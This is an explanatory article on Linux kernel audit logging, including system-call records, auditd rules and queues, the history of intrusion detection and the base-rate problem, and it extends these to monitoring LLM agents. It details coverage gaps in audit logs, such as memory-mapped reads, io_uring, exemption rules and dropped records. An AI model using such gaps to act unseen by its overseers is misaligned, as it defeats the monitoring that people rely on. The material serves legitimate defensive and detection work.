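# Kernel-level audit logging and its use in intrusion detection, from servers to LLM agents

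## System calls, audit logs and host intrusion detection

Kernel-level audit logging records the operations that the kernel, the core of the operating system, carries out for programs. When a program starts another program, opens a file or connects to a remote machine, the kernel performs the operation, and a logging facility can record at that moment which program made the request, which user's account it ran under, and whether the request succeeded. Investigators read these logs after a break-in to work out what happened. Host intrusion detection systems search them for signs of an attack, whereas network systems examine traffic between machines. The practice goes back to shared mainframes and now extends to LLM agents, programs in which a language model chooses commands and runs them.

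### The boundary between a program and the kernel

A processor runs code in one of two modes. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where they can calculate and change their own memory but cannot directly control the disk or the network card. If a program tries to, the processor raises an exception and the operating system will probably kill the program, according to *Mechanism*, a chapter of an operating systems textbook (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019). The kernel runs in kernel mode, without these limits. "User space" means everything that runs outside the kernel, and a process is a running program together with its memory and open files.

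To do anything outside its own memory, a process makes a system call, a request to the kernel for a particular service. The process puts the service's number and any details, such as a file name, in agreed places and executes an instruction called a trap. The trap switches the processor to kernel mode and jumps to an address that the kernel set when the machine started, so the process cannot choose which kernel code runs. The kernel checks the request, carries it out or refuses it, and returns control to the process in user mode.

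Programmers rarely write this sequence themselves. As the Linux man-pages' *syscalls* explains, programs generally call wrapper functions in a library such as glibc, the usual C library on Linux. But a program can also execute the trap directly, so a log kept in the library would miss requests that a log kept in the kernel would include.

A short command shows the boundary at work. Suppose that a file named foo holds the word "hello" and that a user types `cat foo` to print it. The shell first makes system calls of its own, to create a new process and load the cat program into it. Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2021), in *Interlude*, then follow cat with strace, a Linux tool that lists a program's system calls as it runs. Leaving out the start-up work, they find five:

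| System call | Value returned | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| open foo, for reading only | 3 | The kernel opens the file and gives it the number 3 |
| read from 3 | 6 | Six bytes arrive: five letters and an end-of-line mark |
| write to 1 | 6 | The six bytes go to the screen |
| read from 3 | 0 | Nothing remains in the file |
| close 3 | 0 | The process gives up the file |

The number 3 is a file descriptor. The Linux man-pages' *open(2)* defines it as a small, non-negative integer that indexes the process's table of open files. Every process normally starts with three descriptors, 0 for input, 1 for output and 2 for error messages, so the first file that cat opens becomes 3. Network connections get descriptors too. The log entry for a read contains 3 rather than foo, and 3 may be a different file in another process, so anyone reading the log has to find the earlier open to learn what the process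 read.

The text that cat prints cannot alter this sequence. If someone replaced cat with a version that printed "file not found" while sending the contents of foo to another machine, that version would still open the file and the network connection through the kernel.

An action that goes through the kernel is not always logged, however. A collector (the software that takes events from the kernel and delivers them to a log or a detector) has to be running, cover that system call and keep up with the load. Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024) found in *eAudit* that several existing collectors dropped a large share of events when the machine was busy. Once a process has asked the kernel to map a file into its memory, it can also read the contents without further system calls, so the log will hold the mapping but not the separate reads. Calculation inside the process is never logged, because it needs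 no system calls either.

### What an audit log is for

NIST's *Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin from the US standards institute, lists four purposes for audit records: holding individuals accountable, reconstructing events, detecting intrusions and analysing faults. Accountability matters most when people misuse access they are allowed to have. In the bulletin's example, staff in a personnel office may all open the files in their charge. If one employee prints far more records than the others, perhaps to sell them, each access is permitted and only the accumulated log shows the unusual volume. To reconstruct events, an investigator works backwards from a damaged file or a crashed system through the steps that led there. Later researchers built graphs of processes, files and connections for the same purpose.

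An audit log must show who was responsible for an action if it is to support accountability. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987), written for makers of computers that handled US classified data, required enough detail to trace an action to the person or process that took it, or on whose behalf it was taken. It also required the recording mechanism to be inside the part of the system that enforces security and protected from unauthorised changes, because a log is unreliable if a program can edit the record of its own actions.

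Many applications keep their own logs, which are often more meaningful than anything the kernel can record. A mail program can log who wrote to whom. A database can log which rows and columns a user read, while a system-level log may show little more than that the database program ran. NIST recommends application logs for this finer detail.

An application log records only what passes through the application and what its developers chose to log. A 1980 study by James P. Anderson's consulting firm pointed out that programmers with direct access to a database's files could read them without leaving a trace in the application's log. More recently, Sekar and colleagues noted that malware doesn't write application logs for defenders to use, and neither does an attacker typing commands in a remote session. The kernel's log covers all of these programs in the same way, but it describes their activity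 only as low-level operations such as opens, reads and connections.

An attacker who takes control of the kernel can also interfere with its audit logging, which is one reason operators copy logs to a separate machine. Even then, records still waiting in the first machine's memory remain exposed.

### From audit trails to intrusion detection

James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) is the usual starting point for histories of intrusion detection. Axelsson (1999) calls it the seminal paper that researchers most often mention, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The mainframes of Anderson's client already produced audit records, but as a by-product of accounting, and most of them went to data-processing staff. Anderson proposed giving security officers a version they could use.

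The study ranked internal threats by how hard they would be to detect in audit records. A masquerader uses a stolen identity, which should show up as extra or oddly timed activity because it adds to the real user's own. A legitimate user who abuses real permissions is harder to detect. The "clandestine" user is the hardest, because they have seized enough control of the machine to operate below the level at which it records activity.

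Anderson suggested finding the first two by learning the normal range of each measurable quantity, such as the time of day, the length of a session or the volume of data read, and reporting whatever fell outside it. The prototype flagged a session if any measure lay more than 2.58 standard deviations from its average. Anderson took this to cover the outer five per cent of cases, but for a normal distribution it is nearer one per cent. At either rate, harmless sessions will regularly be flagged. In a worked example, Anderson scored five users by how much their hourly logons differed between two days. The scores were 0, 8, 11, 41 and 107, and the two highest would have been reported to the security officer. A high score might equally come from an intruder or from a user with irregular habits, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish them.

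Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* turned this approach into a general design that did not depend on any one computer or type of attack. Audit records describe actions by subjects (users and the processes acting for them) on objects such as files. The system uses these records to build statistical profiles of how each subject usually acts on each object, then compares new records with the profiles and reports any that deviate.

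Anderson's ranges and Denning's profiles are both forms of anomaly detection, in which the system learns what is normal and flags deviations from it. The alternative is rule-based detection, in which someone writes patterns in advance, often called signatures, that match bad behaviour. A simple rule can catch repeated failed logins. Anomaly detection is better suited to noticing when a user who always logs in at nine in the morning logs in at half past four, since no general rule forbids working at that hour.

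*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) compares rule-based detection with anomaly detection. Rules detect known attacks quickly, but they struggle to detect new ones and need regular updates. A broader rule catches more variants of an attack but also flags more innocent behaviour. Anomaly detection may catch new attacks and the abuse of legitimate permissions, but it tends to use more computing resources, and a system that keeps learning may come to classify an intruder's behaviour as normal.

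### Measuring a detector

Four counts describe how a detector did on a set of cases whose true nature is known. True positives are harmful cases that it flagged, and false negatives are harmful cases that it missed. False positives are harmless cases that it flagged, and true negatives are harmless cases that it let pass. Three ratios follow:

- true-positive rate = true positives ÷ all harmful cases
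- false-positive rate = false positives ÷ all harmless cases
- precision = true positives ÷ all flagged cases

The first two ratios describe the detector's behaviour on each kind of case separately. Precision is the probability that an alarm is real, which is what the person on duty needs to know when one goes off.

Many detectors give each case a score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless cases. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation of the two groups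 gives 1. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it does not reflect how rare harmful cases are, because each rate is calculated within its own group.

### The base-rate problem

When malicious events are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a machine produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious, and a detector catches all 10 with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Its AUROC is at least 0.999, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless events. The operator gets about 1,010 alarms a day, of which 10 are real, so precision is about 1 per cent.

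The general relation comes from Bayes' theorem. If *b* is the base rate (the share of all cases that are harmful), *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *bt* ÷ (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is tiny, 1 − *b* is almost 1 and the false-positive term is much larger than the true-positive term. Better detection can hardly help, since the detector in the example already catches all 10. If it caught only 7, precision would fall from 1 per cent to 0.7 per cent. A lower false-positive rate would help, but it would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000, for half of the alarms to be real.

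Axelsson reached the same order of magnitude by assuming a site with a few dozen users, 1,000,000 audit records a day and two intrusions a day that each touch ten records. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66 per cent of alarms would be real if detection were perfect, and 58 per cent with a more realistic true-positive rate of 0.7. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only around 2 per cent would be real. Axelsson expected operators to start ignoring alarms long before the share fell that low, but inferred this from studies of power stations and paper mills because nobody had yet tested it with security staff.

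Every result that Axelsson classed as anomaly detection had a false-positive rate at least ten times too high to meet that requirement. Two detectors that worked on system-call traces came close to meeting it, as did the best rule-based entrant in an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency. However, Axelsson doubted that the DARPA test had included enough unfamiliar but harmless activity. These results are now a quarter of a century old, but the arithmetic behind the requirement still holds.

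Precision depends on what counts as a case, and Axelsson stated that he was assuming ten records per event. Suppose instead that a detector judges whole sessions, and 10 of the day's 1,000 sessions are malicious. The same two rates now give about one false alarm to 10 true ones, and precision rises to 91 per cent. On a test set in which half the cases are malicious, it would be 99.9 per cent. A published precision therefore means little without the unit and the share of malicious cases. A false-positive rate that is low enough for sessions may produce an unmanageable number of false alarms when applied to events.

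### LLM agents

An LLM agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It receives a task, calls a tool such as a shell, an editor or a web client, reads the result and decides on the next call. A mail server runs code written beforehand, and its system calls fall into patterns that a detector can learn, whereas an agent generates its commands at run time from its instructions and whatever it has read. This makes its normal behaviour harder to describe in advance, whether by a person writing rules or a system learning a profile. To repair a failing test, for example, an agent may install packages, start a compiler, write a short program and run it, but the next task may require none of these. Anderson encountered a smaller version of this problem with users who logged on at all hours, for whom "outside normal hours" had no meaning. The agent's own software usually keeps an application-layer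 log of prompts, replies and tool calls, which supplies context that kernel events lack. But if the agent runs a script, that log may contain the command and its printed output, while the files the script opened and the machines it contacted appear only in the kernel's record.

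## What process, file and network events record

When a script opens a file, Linux's built-in audit facility can write one line about the system call, another about the script's working directory and a third about the file. Each line is an audit record, and the records for one action make up an audit event. According to Red Hat's *Guide to writing well formed audit events*, an event should record "who did what to whom and what was the result". The "who" is usually a process acting for a user. The "whom" may be a file, another process, a user account or a socket, which is one end of a network connection.

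*ProGQL* (2025), a query system for investigating attacks, models an event as a process, an operation and an object, and classifies it as a process, file or network event by the type of object. Starting a program is a process event, renaming a file is a file event, and sending a message through a socket is a network event.

### Three events from one script

The records below are constructed, and they omit fields that the example does not need. A Python script named fetch.py starts, opens its configuration file and connects to a server. The first event is the start:

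```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1773306000.120:4101): arch=c000003e syscall=59 success=yes exit=0 items=3 ppid=2140 pid=2151 auid=1000 uid=0 ses=7 comm="fetch.py" exe="/usr/bin/python3"
type=EXECVE msg=audit(1773306000.120:4101): argc=2 a0="/usr/bin/python3" a1="./fetch.py"
type=CWD msg=audit(1773306000.120:4101): cwd="/srv/app"
type=PATH msg=audit(1773306000.120:4101): item=0 name="./fetch.py" inode=524301 nametype=NORMAL
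type=PROCTITLE msg=audit(1773306000.120:4101): proctitle=2F7573722F62696E2F707974686F6E33002E2F66657463682E7079
```

The script then opens its configuration file:

```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1773306000.163:4187): arch=c000003e syscall=257 success=yes exit=3 a0=ffffff9c a1=7f3a5c1e2b40 a2=80000 a3=0 items=1 ppid=2140 pid=2151 auid=1000 uid=0 ses=7 comm="fetch.py" exe="/usr/bin/python3"
type=CWD msg=audit(1773306000.163:4187): cwd="/srv/app"
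type=PATH msg=audit(1773306000.163:4187): item=0 name="settings.ini" inode=524310 mode=0100600 ouid=0 nametype=NORMAL
```

Finally it connects to the server:

```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1773306000.171:4203): arch=c000003e syscall=42 success=yes exit=0 a0=4 a1=7ffd20b6e310 a2=10 items=0 ppid=2140 pid=2151 auid=1000 uid=0 ses=7 comm="fetch.py" exe="/usr/bin/python3"
type=SOCKADDR msg=audit(1773306000.171:4203): saddr=020001BBCB00710A0000000000000000
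```

All records of an event share the time and serial number in the msg field. The time counts seconds from the start of 1970, so the script started 120 milliseconds after 09:00 UTC on 12 March 2026. The serial number distinguishes events that occur in the same millisecond. Numbers 4102 to 4186 belong to other events, many of them probably from the Python interpreter opening its own libraries.

The kernel code that writes these records, Faith's *auditsc.c*, timestamps a system call when it begins but normally assigns the serial number when it ends. A connect call that waits 30 seconds for an answer therefore has an early timestamp and a late serial number, so sorting a log by timestamp can give a different order from sorting it by serial number.

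The SYSCALL record identifies the call by number. The value arch=c000003e denotes a 64-bit x86 processor, on which 59 is execve (start a program), 257 is openat (a variant of open) and 42 is connect. The exit field holds the call's return value. For openat this is the new file descriptor, here 3. For execve and connect, 0 means success.

The fields a0 to a3 hold the call's first four arguments in hexadecimal (base 16). In the connect event, a0=4 is the socket's descriptor and a2=10 is the length of the server's address, 16 bytes. a1 is a pointer, the location in the script's memory where that address was stored. Grubb (2008), a Red Hat developer, explained in the mailing-list reply *What does each audit record field mean?* that all four values are integers and that the kernel does not follow pointers to fill them in. File names, program arguments and network addresses therefore need separate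 records.

The script ran as process 2151, started by process 2140, and uid=0 means that it ran as root, the administrator's account. The auid field holds the login user ID. Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files* explains that the system sets this ID at login and every later process inherits it, even after the user switches accounts. Here someone logged in as user 1000 and became root before starting the script. The uid field alone would have shown only root, an account that several administrators might share. The session number, ses=7, separates this login from others by the same user. Services that start at boot have no login, so their auid is 4294967295, meaning "not set". LLM agents started from the same login share an auid, so the field cannot be used to tell them apart.

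The exe field contains the file that the kernel loaded, which for a script is the interpreter. Every Python script on the machine could produce exe="/usr/bin/python3", so an analyst also needs the comm field, a short command name. If the user had typed `python3 fetch.py`, comm would also have been "python3", and only the arguments would have included the script's name. A process can change its own comm, so comm is weaker evidence than exe.

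The EXECVE record lists the arguments the program started with, and the kernel splits very long arguments over several records. PROCTITLE repeats the command line in hexadecimal but keeps only the first 128 bytes. The other two events would have the same PROCTITLE record, omitted here. For security, any value containing spaces, quotation marks or control characters is logged entirely in hexadecimal. Users choose file and process names, and according to Red Hat's guide, a crafted name might otherwise make a log parser attribute an event to another account.

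The script requested "settings.ini" without a directory. The CWD record gives the working directory, so the full path is /srv/app/settings.ini. The inode number identifies the file within its storage device. An investigator needs both the path and the inode number, since many editors save a file by replacing it with a new copy, which keeps the path but changes the inode. The items field counts the PATH records. The first event has three, for the script, the interpreter and the loader for the interpreter's libraries, but only the script's appears above.

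**The server.** The SOCKADDR record contains the address structure that the script passed to the kernel:

| Part of saddr | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0200 | Address family 2, IPv4 |
| 01BB | Port 443, normally used for encrypted web traffic |
| CB00710A | Address 203.0.113.10 |
| Sixteen zeros | Padding |

The field is longer when it holds an IPv6 address. *What You Need to Know About Linux Auditing* (Nyckowski, 2022) shows a real event from the download tool curl in which the field decodes to an IPv6 address and port 80.

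The three events share the process ID 2151, so they can be read as one sequence. Someone who had logged in as user 1000 and become root ran fetch.py in /srv/app. The script opened settings.ini as descriptor 3, and 8 milliseconds later connected descriptor 4 to port 443 at 203.0.113.10. These events do not show that it read the settings or sent anything. If the log also held a read by process 2151 with a0=3 and exit=412, followed by a write with a0=4 and exit=530, it would show that the script read 412 bytes from the settings file and then passed 530 bytes to the kernel to send to the server. It would still not show whether the 530 bytes included anything from the file.

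### How other calls appear

The rest of the common calls use the same records, but the useful information moves between fields:

| Call | Value in exit | Where to find the object |
|---|---|---|
| clone or fork | ID of the new process | exit |
| execve | 0 | PATH and EXECVE |
| exit_group | Field absent | The calling process itself |
| open | New descriptor | PATH |
| read or write | Number of bytes moved | Descriptor in a0 |
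| rename or delete | 0 | Several PATH records |
| chmod (change permissions) | 0 | PATH |
| socket | New descriptor | No address yet |
| connect | 0 | Descriptor in a0, address in SOCKADDR |
| accept | Descriptor of the new connection | SOCKADDR |
| send or receive | Number of bytes moved | Descriptor in a0, sometimes also SOCKADDR |

A shell usually starts a command by calling clone to copy itself, and the copy then calls execve to replace its program. Execve does not change the process ID, so one ID can appear with two different values of exe. The ppid field gives the parent at the time of the event. If the parent ends before the child, the kernel assigns the child a new parent and later events show a different ppid, so the clone event is better evidence of which process started the child. Clone also creates threads, which run in parallel inside one process. Threads in the same process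 share a pid value, and the log does not show which of them made a call.

A successful exit_group call never returns, so its record has no success or exit field, and the program's final status is in the a0 field. A process killed by another process never makes this call. Since Linux reuses process IDs, an investigator who finds process ID 2151 twice in a long log has to check whether the first process ended before the second entry. When one process sends a signal to another or attaches to it as a debugger, an additional OBJ_PID record can identify the target by its process ID, user, session and command name.

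The nametype field in each PATH record identifies its part in a compound file action. A rename typically produces two PARENT records for the old and new directories, a DELETE record for the old name and a CREATE record for the new one. In a chmod event, the PATH record contains the old mode because the kernel copies it before making the change. The new permissions are among the arguments in the SYSCALL record. If a program changes permissions through a file descriptor with fchmod, the PATH record has an inode but no name.

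Whether an event includes a network address depends on how the program made the call. The kernel's network code, *socket.c* by Zborowski, Biro and van Kempen, passes an address to the audit system when it copies one between the program and the kernel. Connect always copies an address. Accept copies one only if the server requested the other side's address, and accept events had no SOCKADDR record until Grubb added it in 2006, after a user needed the address to follow information between machines. An ordinary read or write on an established connection copies no address, so its event identifies the connection only by a descriptor.

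### Tracing a descriptor to its origin

A read from descriptor 4 may be a file event or a network event, and the SYSCALL record has the same form in both cases. To interpret it, an investigator searches backwards for the last call that returned descriptor 4 to that process. If that call was open, its PATH record names the file. If it was socket, the later connect event gives the remote address. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) groups open, socket, connect and accept as "data endpoint creation" in its list of calls to monitor.

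The search has to account for every change to a process's table of descriptors. After a process closes a descriptor, the kernel may give the same number to a different file. The dup family of calls makes a second number refer to the same open file, and pipe creates two connected descriptors, which the kernel logs in an FD_PAIR record. A new process also inherits its parent's descriptors, and *ProPatrol* (2018), a system for investigating attacks, has to account for this when it follows information between processes.

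Suppose a user types `./fetch.py > out.txt`. The shell forks a copy of itself, which opens out.txt, uses a dup call to make descriptor 1 refer to it, and then calls execve to run the script. The script writes to descriptor 1 without opening out.txt itself. If the log lacks the dup call, the output seems to have gone to the screen.

For this reason, Sekar and colleagues configured the collectors in their comparison to log calls that create or modify descriptors, as well as reads and writes. Their full list had 80 system calls. Even if every such call is logged, an analyst cannot resolve a descriptor that a process obtained before logging began, so the log may lack the origin of some of a long-running server's connections.

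Descriptors are less informative when a process maps a file into its memory. The SYSCALL record keeps only the first four of the mmap call's six arguments. The descriptor is the fifth, so the kernel adds an MMAP record with the descriptor and the mapping's flags. Together the two records identify the file (once an analyst has traced the descriptor), the length of the mapping and whether the process may read, change or execute its contents. Neither record includes the sixth argument, which is the mapping's starting position in the file.

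A process can keep using a memory-mapped file after closing its descriptor. The log doesn't record reads made through the mapping, so mapping a 1-gigabyte database and reading one entry produces the same event as reading all of it. If the mapping is shared and writable, the process can also change the file without producing another event. A program that reconstructs data flows can count every mapping as a full read, which overstates how much was read, or ignore mappings and miss real transfers.

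### Attempts and completed operations

The audit system normally writes a system-call event when the call ends, so the event can include the result. Red Hat's documentation decodes an event in which a user ran cat on /etc/ssh/sshd_config, the settings file for remote logins. The SYSCALL record has success=no and exit=-13, the code for "permission denied". The PATH record shows that root owns the file and only its owner may read it, so cat, which ran as user 1000, could not open it.

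Whether a call succeeded matters to anyone building a provenance graph, which joins processes, files and connections by the events through which one could affect another. An edge from sshd_config to cat would mean that the file's contents could have reached the process. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such a graph must contain only operations that occurred, but that blocked attempts are still valuable because they reveal what an attacker tried to do. Failed calls that a graph builder discards may therefore be worth keeping for intrusion detection. Many will be harmless, like the one in the message that Grubb answered in 2008, in which the text editor vim tried to open a file that did not exist (exit=-2).

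The success field can also be misleading for connections. A program may ask the kernel to start a connection and return at once so that it can do other work. The call then returns -115 ("operation now in progress"), and the log shows success=no even if the connection opens a moment later. An investigator who kept only successful connect events would miss that connection, though later reads and writes on the same descriptor can show that it worked.

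A successful open does not mean that the process read the file. A successful write to a socket means only that the kernel accepted the data, and the remote machine may never have received it. For reads and writes, the exit field is a more reliable measure of the data transferred than the requested size, because a program may ask to write 4,096 bytes and the kernel may accept only 1,000.

### What the events leave out

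System-call events usually omit the data being read or written. A read event contains the location and size of the memory buffer but not the bytes the kernel put there. Sekar and colleagues likewise logged every argument except the data buffers of calls such as read and write. The log also doesn't keep copies of the files involved. If someone has edited fetch.py since March, the event identifies the script but not the version that ran.

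Recording the buffers would not reveal the contents of most web traffic. A program that uses HTTPS typically encrypts its request in its own memory before calling write, so the kernel receives only encrypted bytes. The connect event doesn't include the web address either, only the IP address 203.0.113.10, which may serve hundreds of sites. The lookup that turned a name into that IP address was a separate, earlier exchange.

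A process can calculate, search data it has already read or decode a hidden instruction without producing an event. Some attacks also begin inside a process's memory. Houssel and colleagues note that exploiting a memory error such as a heap overflow, in which a program writes past the end of an allocated block, may be invisible to the kernel, though the attacker's next actions usually are not.

Linux audit records also lack some context that the kernel could supply, such as which container a process belongs to. The audit system predates containers, which isolate programs while sharing one kernel. Two containers can each have a file called /etc/app.conf, so the path alone may not identify the file. Houssel and colleagues point to two research systems, Winnower and Clarion, that group audit events by container afterwards.

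Programs can also submit operations through io_uring, a Linux interface for queuing many requests at once. The kernel has a different record type for these operations, URINGOP, which includes the operation, its result, and the process and user IDs. The record itself omits the login user ID, session, executable and arguments.

No field records the reason for an action. The owner of account 1000 may have run fetch.py for a normal job or by mistake, or an attacker may have run it with a stolen password, and all three cases could produce identical records. A command's arguments sometimes hint at the reason, for example by naming a backup folder, but whoever typed the command chose them and could have made them misleading.

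## How the Linux audit subsystem collects events

The Linux audit subsystem consists of kernel code that produces audit records, a background program called auditd that stores them, and tools for searching the log. Auditd can write to a local file or to a central server, according to Linux Audit's *Audit kernel repository*. Administrators load rules into the kernel to choose which system calls to log.

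Installing auditd doesn't always turn on system-call logging. Grubb's *auditctl(8)* (2023), the manual for the tool that loads audit rules, notes that many systems have a default rule that makes every new process skip the others, usually to avoid a small loss of speed. These systems still log events that don't depend on rules, such as logins, but a script can start, change files and connect to a server without producing a system-call event.

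### From system call to log file

When a shell starts fetch.py, the script from the earlier example, it first calls clone to create a process. The kernel checks the new process against the task list, a set of rules it uses only when a process is created. If no rule excludes the process, the kernel gives it an audit context, an area of kernel memory for details of the system call in progress. The default rule that switches off system-call logging is on this list. Deleting it affects only processes created afterwards, so a server that was already running will produce no system-call events until someone restarts it.

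The new process then calls execve to load the script. The kernel saves the call's number, arguments and start time in the context. While it carries out the call, it adds the working directory and the paths and inode numbers of the files involved. When the call ends, the kernel adds the result and compares the context with the rules on the exit list. If a rule requires an event, the kernel turns the context into the SYSCALL, EXECVE, CWD, PATH and PROCTITLE records. Otherwise it clears the details and logs nothing. The script has already started by this point, so an audit rule cannot prevent an action.

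The context lasts as long as the process, and new events can include outdated details from it. Briggs describes one case in the patch *audit*. When systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux machines, creates a process, it briefly gives the process a temporary name. If the process makes a logged call during that time, the context keeps the temporary name, and PROCTITLE records still contain it after the real program has loaded. Briggs proposed clearing the stored name at each execve.

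The kernel queues each record in memory, so the process can usually continue without waiting for the disk. A kernel thread called kauditd takes records from the queue and sends them to auditd through a netlink socket, a channel between the kernel and ordinary programs. It also multicasts a copy to any other authorised program that is listening.

If auditd briefly cannot accept a record, kauditd moves the record to a retry queue. If no daemon is listening, the record goes to a hold queue. Moore, the subsystem's maintainer, introduced these queues and made kauditd empty the hold queue first, then the retry queue, then the main queue, which keeps the records in order. In a later change, Moore explained that the hold queue exists to store the events that led up to auditd going offline, perhaps for a long time. An investigator may need those events to find out why auditd stopped.

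By default, auditd writes the records to /var/log/audit/audit.log. It can also pass them to plugins, separate programs that may run a detector or forward events to another machine. Records from different events can be interleaved in this stream, and Grubb's *auditd.conf(5)* (2025) warns that the records of one event may arrive out of order. A program that reads the stream has to keep several incomplete events in memory and match records by serial number. The standard search tools treat an event as complete when they reach its PROCTITLE record or an end-of-event marker, or when the event is more than two seconds old.

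### Writing rules

Administrators normally keep their rules in a file, and a service loads them into the kernel when the machine starts. Linux Audit's *Releases* lists the separation of rule loading from event logging as a main feature of version 4.0 of the audit tools. The following rule records program starts by people who have logged in:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve,execveat -F auid>=1000 -F auid!=unset -k program-start
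```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| -a always,exit | Add the rule to the end of the exit list, and create an event when it matches |
| -F arch=b64 | Consider only 64-bit system calls |
| -S execve,execveat | Match the two calls that load a program |
| -F auid>=1000 | Require a login user ID of at least 1000, where ordinary accounts usually begin |
| -F auid!=unset | Require that a login user ID exists |
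| -k program-start | Add this key to the event |

The rule records a call only if it satisfies every -F condition. The second auid condition is needed because 4294967295, the value for "not set", is greater than 1000. Without this condition, the rule would also record programs started by services that start at boot. If an LLM agent runs as such a service, the administrator has to leave out the second auid condition to record the agent's commands.

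Many 64-bit machines can also run 32-bit programs, which use different system call numbers. On x86 processors, execve is number 59 for 64-bit programs and 11 for 32-bit ones. Grubb's *audit.rules(7)* (2023) therefore advises administrators to write system call rules in pairs, one with b64 and one with b32.

A rule can test the first four arguments of a system call only as numbers. Since a program passes text to the kernel as a pointer, no rule can select commands by their command-line arguments. An administrator can restrict the rule to one program with the `exe` field, or record every program start and search the arguments afterwards. For that search, `ausearch -k program-start` finds all events with the rule's key, which several rules that serve the same purpose can share.

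A second rule records changes in the directory that contains fetch.py:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/srv/app/ -F perm=wa -k app-change
```

The dir field covers the directory and everything below it, whereas a path field would cover one file. In perm=wa, the w stands for writing and the a for changing attributes such as a file's permissions. The kernel selects the system calls that do these things, so the rule needs no -S. For writing, it checks whether a program opens a file for writing and leaves out the write call, because individual writes would overwhelm the log. The rule produces no event when fetch.py opens settings.ini to read it. It produces one event each time an editor opens the file for writing, regardless of whether or how often the editor then writes to it.

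Kernel developers have to update these categories as Linux gains new system calls. For example, a set of changes for Linux 7.0, *audit/audit-pr-20260203* (Moore, 2026), added fchmodat2, a newer call for changing permissions, to the attribute-change category. A user of auditd 4.0.2 also reported on the audit mailing list that rules failed to load when they named a path that did not exist yet, which is a problem for directories created late in start-up or at first login.

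Both example rules are on the exit list, where administrators place most rules. The kernel has six lists:

| List | When the kernel checks it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| task | When it creates a process | Exempt new processes from system-call rules |
| exit | When a system call ends | Choose which calls and files to log |
| io_uring | When a program uses the io_uring interface | Log operations queued through io_uring |
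| user | When a program submits its own audit message | Discard selected messages |
| exclude | When it starts to create a record | Discard records by type, user or program |
| filesystem | When an operation involves a certain file system | Discard events from debugfs or tracefs, which are used for debugging |

A rule for openat on the exit list does not cover files opened through io_uring, so that interface needs a rule of its own.

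Within a list, the first matching rule decides the outcome. Suppose that a deployment program updates /srv/app every night and fills the log with expected changes. The administrator can exempt it with this rule:

```
-a never,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/srv/app/ -F perm=wa -F exe=/usr/local/bin/deploy
```

The exemption must come before the app-change rule. Otherwise, the app-change rule matches first and the kernel logs the update anyway. The -A option adds a rule to the beginning of a list instead of the end. With the exemption in place, the log will also omit any harmful changes that someone makes through the deployment program. *audit/audit-pr-20260615* (Moore, 2026) fixed two faults in rules that name an executable, for Linux 7.2. One could make the kernel deadlock, and the other prevented administrators from removing a rule after someone had deleted the program it named.

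The kernel compares every system call on the machine with the system-call rules, so long rule lists slow all programs down. Grubb recommends combining several calls into one rule when the other conditions are the same, because the kernel stores the calls as a mask and can check them in a single comparison. The older -w option for watching files still works, but Grubb's manuals mark it as deprecated because it makes the kernel evaluate every system call.

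### When records arrive faster than auditd reads them

The backlog limit sets how many records, rather than events, may wait in the kernel's main queue. The kernel's default is 64. Starting fetch.py produces eight records (one SYSCALL, one EXECVE, one CWD, three PATH, one PROCTITLE and an end-of-event marker), so about eight such events would fill the queue.

When the queue is over its limit, the kernel wakes kauditd. In Moore's code for starting a record, the process then sleeps if it is in a part of the kernel that allows sleeping and has not used up the backlog wait time, which is 60 seconds by default. Otherwise, the kernel discards the record and adds one to a counter of lost records. Woodhouse (2005) introduced the wait in the patch *AUDIT*. Before that, the kernel discarded the message immediately.

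Suppose programs generate 20,000 records a second and auditd can read 15,000. The queue grows by 5,000 records a second, so it reaches a limit of 64 records in about 13 milliseconds and a limit of 8,192 in 1.6 seconds. A larger queue can absorb a short burst, but if the load continues, it only takes longer to fill.

If the administrator has set the wait time to zero, the kernel then loses about 5,000 records a second, a quarter of the total, while the programs run at full speed. With a wait time of 60 seconds, the programs pause until kauditd makes room. Together they can generate only 15,000 records a second, so a job that would have taken 30 seconds takes about 40. The kernel may still lose some records, because certain parts of it cannot sleep and a long stall can use up the wait time.

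A waiting process has already carried out its operation but has not received the result. To its user, an ordinary action such as opening a file seems to hang, and signals cannot interrupt the wait. All processes share the queue, so one busy program can delay others or cause the loss of their records. The kernel never makes auditd wait because auditd has to stay awake to drain the queue, as Moore explains in the commit *audit*. The same commit gave each waiting task its own timer so that the tasks would not all wake at once.

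An administrator can also set a rate limit in records per second, but there is none by default. Above the limit, the kernel drops records even if the queue has room. Until Linux 6.18, it also leaked memory when it dropped these records. *audit/audit-pr-20250926* (Moore, 2025) included the fix.

The failure mode determines what else the kernel does when it loses a record or meets another critical error:

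| Failure mode | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Continue silently |
| 1 (default) | Print a message to the kernel's own log |
| 2 | Panic, which halts the machine |

Grubb's manual says that administrators of secure environments will probably want mode 2. This mode stops the machine when the kernel detects lost audit records, so a burst of harmless activity can take the machine offline. Grubb (2013) told a user that this setting covers only kernel errors and that auditd has its own settings for failures such as a full disk.

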